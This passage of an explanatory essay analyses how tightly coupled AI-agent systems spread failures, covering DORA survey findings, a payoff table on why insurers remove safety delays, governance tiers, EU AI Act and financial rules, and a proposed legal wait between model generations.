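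NASA faced this choice constantly with the Space Shuttle. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly despite unresolved problems. Flying more missions made it easier to get funding. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave all Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a milestone in building the International Space Station, although managers said safety came first.

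### Whether looser coupling slows work down

Some kinds of loosening save time, although others, such as an overnight queue, add a wait. If two programs are separate enough, each team can change its own without waiting to consult the other. Gene Kim writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that Amazon's move from one large program to thousands of small services helped it release software 136,000 times a day in 2015.

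DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. Those who relied more on AI reported higher throughput (more changes reached users) than otherwise similar respondents, but also more instability (more releases needed urgent repair or unplanned follow-up work). In the previous year's survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. By 2025, the link with throughput had reversed, but AI use was still linked to more instability.

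DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm among people who used AI more. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA checked this to test some people's argument that instability matters less when AI also helps teams repair faults quickly.

When Google Cloud (2025) announced the results, it made a stronger claim about coupling. It said teams with loosely coupled software and fast feedback gain from AI, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes gain little or nothing. If that is right, a company would have to loosen its systems to get the speed, so the supposed trade-off between speed and loose coupling partly disappears.

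The evidence for this is thin. DORA identified seven practices that went with larger benefits from AI, and loosely coupled architecture is not one of them. The foreword describes a trial at Adidas in which loosely coupled teams became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to the company's central business-planning software saw little or no benefit. But the first group also got faster feedback, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Adidas also measured productivity partly by counting code changes, which can increase without the product improving.

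One of DORA's seven practices, working in small batches, is closer to the kind of loosening that limits damage. Among teams that made small changes and released few at a time, AI use was associated with better products and less friction at work. Individual effectiveness improved slightly less, probably because people feel most productive when AI writes a lot of code at once. Small batches therefore benefit the team and its users but slightly reduce the gain for the person writing the code.

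These results all come from one survey in which people described their own work, so they show only association. Well-run companies may be better both at using AI and at keeping their software in manageable pieces. The survey is also weak evidence about agents, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background without direct oversight.

More recent sources suggest that the bottleneck moves when AI speeds up one step. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company then had to review its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The software company CircleCI examined more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026),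 reports that success rates had recovered from a five-year low but that most teams were not delivering faster. Unfinished work was piling up because it was easier to start than to review.

DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. The podcast *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises the report's message as "AI without engineering excellence just scales your problems" and mentions that productivity dips during the first one to three months. A company that judges a looser design by its first quarter with AI could therefore blame the design for a dip that would have happened anyway.

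### Why companies choose too little slack

Looser coupling can be worth its cost to a group of companies but not to any one of them. Suppose two insurers share a payment network, and each can remove a delay before its payments. Removing the delay saves a company $2 million a year. It also adds $3 million a year to the expected losses from cascades, but each company bears only half of that increase.

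| | B keeps its delay | B removes its delay |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its delay | A: $0; B: $0 | A: loses $1.5 million; B: gains $0.5 million |
| A removes its delay | A: gains $0.5 million; B: loses $1.5 million | A and B: each lose $1 million |

A is $0.5 million better off without its delay whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both drop their delays, each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had kept them.

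The incentive to remove the delay grows with the number of companies. If ten insurers shared the losses, one that removed its delay would bear only $300,000 of the $3 million loss it caused and would come out $1.7 million ahead. If all ten removed their delays, each would again lose $1 million.

Sometimes, though, companies are right to remove a delay. If doing so saved each company $4 million instead of $2 million, both would be $1 million better off without their delays, and a rule that forced them to wait would do harm.

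One solution is to make each company pay for all the losses it causes. In the first example, removing the delay would then cost A $3 million and save it $2 million, so A would keep it. But someone would have to trace each loss to the company that caused it. Reid and colleagues explain why this is difficult with many agents. The record of what happened is often split between them, and some outcomes result from how the agents interact, so there may be no single faulty step. An agent also can't be dismissed or sued, so any penalty has to fall on the organisation responsible for it.

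Companies lose even more by slowing their agents when they are competing for something scarce. After a storm, several insurers' agents may try to book the same hotel rooms for customers whose homes are damaged. If one insurer's agent waits half an hour for a clerk's approval, the others will take the rooms. As in high-speed trading, each company must be at least as fast as its rivals. Maas expects such races to create strong pressure to deploy relatively untested systems, even among organisations nominally committed to safety.

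In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition. They note that companies in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, once competed by cutting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and succeeded commercially, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and left the business. Their analysis excludes military AI, where Maas thinks competition is most dangerous.

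Self-driving cars are an encouraging example for products whose failures are easily traced to one company. When a car hits someone, the public knows which company's car it was. But a cascade among insurers' agents might begin with one company's bad update and grow because another company had not built in a delay, so customers would have trouble telling which insurer to avoid.

### Who can act

How far a company can loosen a system depends on how much of the system it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

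| Tier | Example | Who can loosen the coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The insurer runs every agent in its claims chain | The insurer |
| Federated governance | Insurers and repair firms connect their agents on one platform under agreed rules | Each company for its own agents, and the platform for everyone under those rules |
| Open environments | Agents deal with strangers on the open internet | Each company for its own agents, and groups that adopt shared standards voluntarily |

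In the first tier, the insurer can restore the overnight queue tomorrow. In the second, it can delay its own payments, but it needs the platform's rules to make a competitor do the same. A platform could require every member to cap its payments and to stop when the platform orders. That would solve the problem in the two-company example, as long as members couldn't easily move to a platform with weaker rules.

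In the third tier, nobody can impose such a rule. The insurer can still protect itself, for instance by accepting only a few requests an hour from an unknown agent and holding any payment that agent asks for. This limits the insurer's losses but doesn't protect the agents' other victims.

A company can move to a wider tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes when a customer starts using an AI agent. For example, if a customer's agent files a claim, the insurer no longer governs every agent involved, even though its own chain hasn't changed. In other cases, a company enters a wider tier by choosing to deploy there. Staying out is therefore a form of loosening, and it costs the company the business it could have done there.

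No single operator can reliably stop a cascade that crosses several platforms. In the earlier example of a false claim spreading among agents with ten readers each, the number of agents holding the claim at first grew 1.7-fold each round. Suppose those agents and their readers are spread evenly over five platforms. If one platform halts all its agents, each agent on the other platforms still has eight readers, and the growth factor falls only to 1.5. With three platforms halted it is still 1.1, and the claim starts to die out only when four of the five have stopped.

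Each platform would also bear the losses from its own halt, while most of the benefit went to the others. A platform that halted first might lose customers without stopping anything. The operators would need to agree in advance on a common stop signal and on who may send it.

Reid and colleagues identify such gaps but make no policy recommendations. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers AI incidents more generally. It finds that accountability is fragmented among the companies that build and use a system, that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only", and that the means of enforcement are largely absent.

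### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can halt them in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for many of them.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but apparently not paying claims for spoiled food. The insurer could therefore remove its queue, its clerk and its cancellation window without making its claims chain high-risk. A slow, carefully reviewed system for pricing life insurance would still be on the list.

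The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce any systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market. But the Act doesn't set a minimum delay between the stages of a release or limit how many users may receive a new model at once.

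Financial rules come closer to requiring looser coupling. In the EU, companies that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Before they deploy a new algorithm, they must limit the number and value of its orders and the number of markets it can use. These limits are similar to a staged rollout, although each company decides how large they are.

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, addresses dependence on a few suppliers. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must test their computer systems and consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace. For important functions, they also need a plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors directly oversee the technology suppliers they consider critical, and in November 2025 they named Amazon Web Services among them.

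Backup plans that each look sound by themselves can still fail together. Suppose ten insurers use the same developer's model, and each plans to switch to the same second developer during an outage. If the second developer has spare capacity for only two of them, at least eight will have no working model. A supervisor who sees all ten plans could notice this, but none of the insurers could. The supervisor could then require some of them to keep a simpler fallback, such as paying small claims by hand.

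Switching suppliers also doesn't prevent mistakes that both developers' models make, such as misreading the same dates. Rules written for outages need to cover this case too, for example by requiring a test of whether the main model and the fallback fail on the same invoices.

### Mandatory waits between models

Developers now use each generation of AI models to help build the next, so a hidden fault in one model could affect its successors before anyone finds it. In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would loosen this coupling by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

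The time lost to such a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would make research 20% faster, staff using the old model during a 90-day wait would do work that takes 75 days with the new one, so the company would lose 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 45 days. The loss is therefore largest when AI contributes most to its own development, which is also when a fault could spread fastest from one model to the next.

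David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Parts of the plan could have that effect, because a small developer would find it harder than Anthropic to afford assessments and outside testing. The wait would probably have the opposite effect, because it applies to much stronger models and so would bind the leading companies first, giving the others time to catch up. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to examine each measure separately, but it does not show that the wait is a bad idea.

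The other common doubt is whether a delay achieves much. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled this as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

The estimate comes from a forecasting model and concerns one company's training delay, so it does not measure what a legal wait for every leading developer would achieve. Besides delaying dangerous capabilities, six weeks of security work could also prevent a serious failure at Anthropic, even if the rest of the world hardly slowed down. But the estimate illustrates the incentive problem, because Anthropic alone loses the six weeks while everyone benefits from the two or three days. A US law would make Anthropic's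 American competitors wait too, so each company would lose less ground, but it would not necessarily bind developers in other countries.
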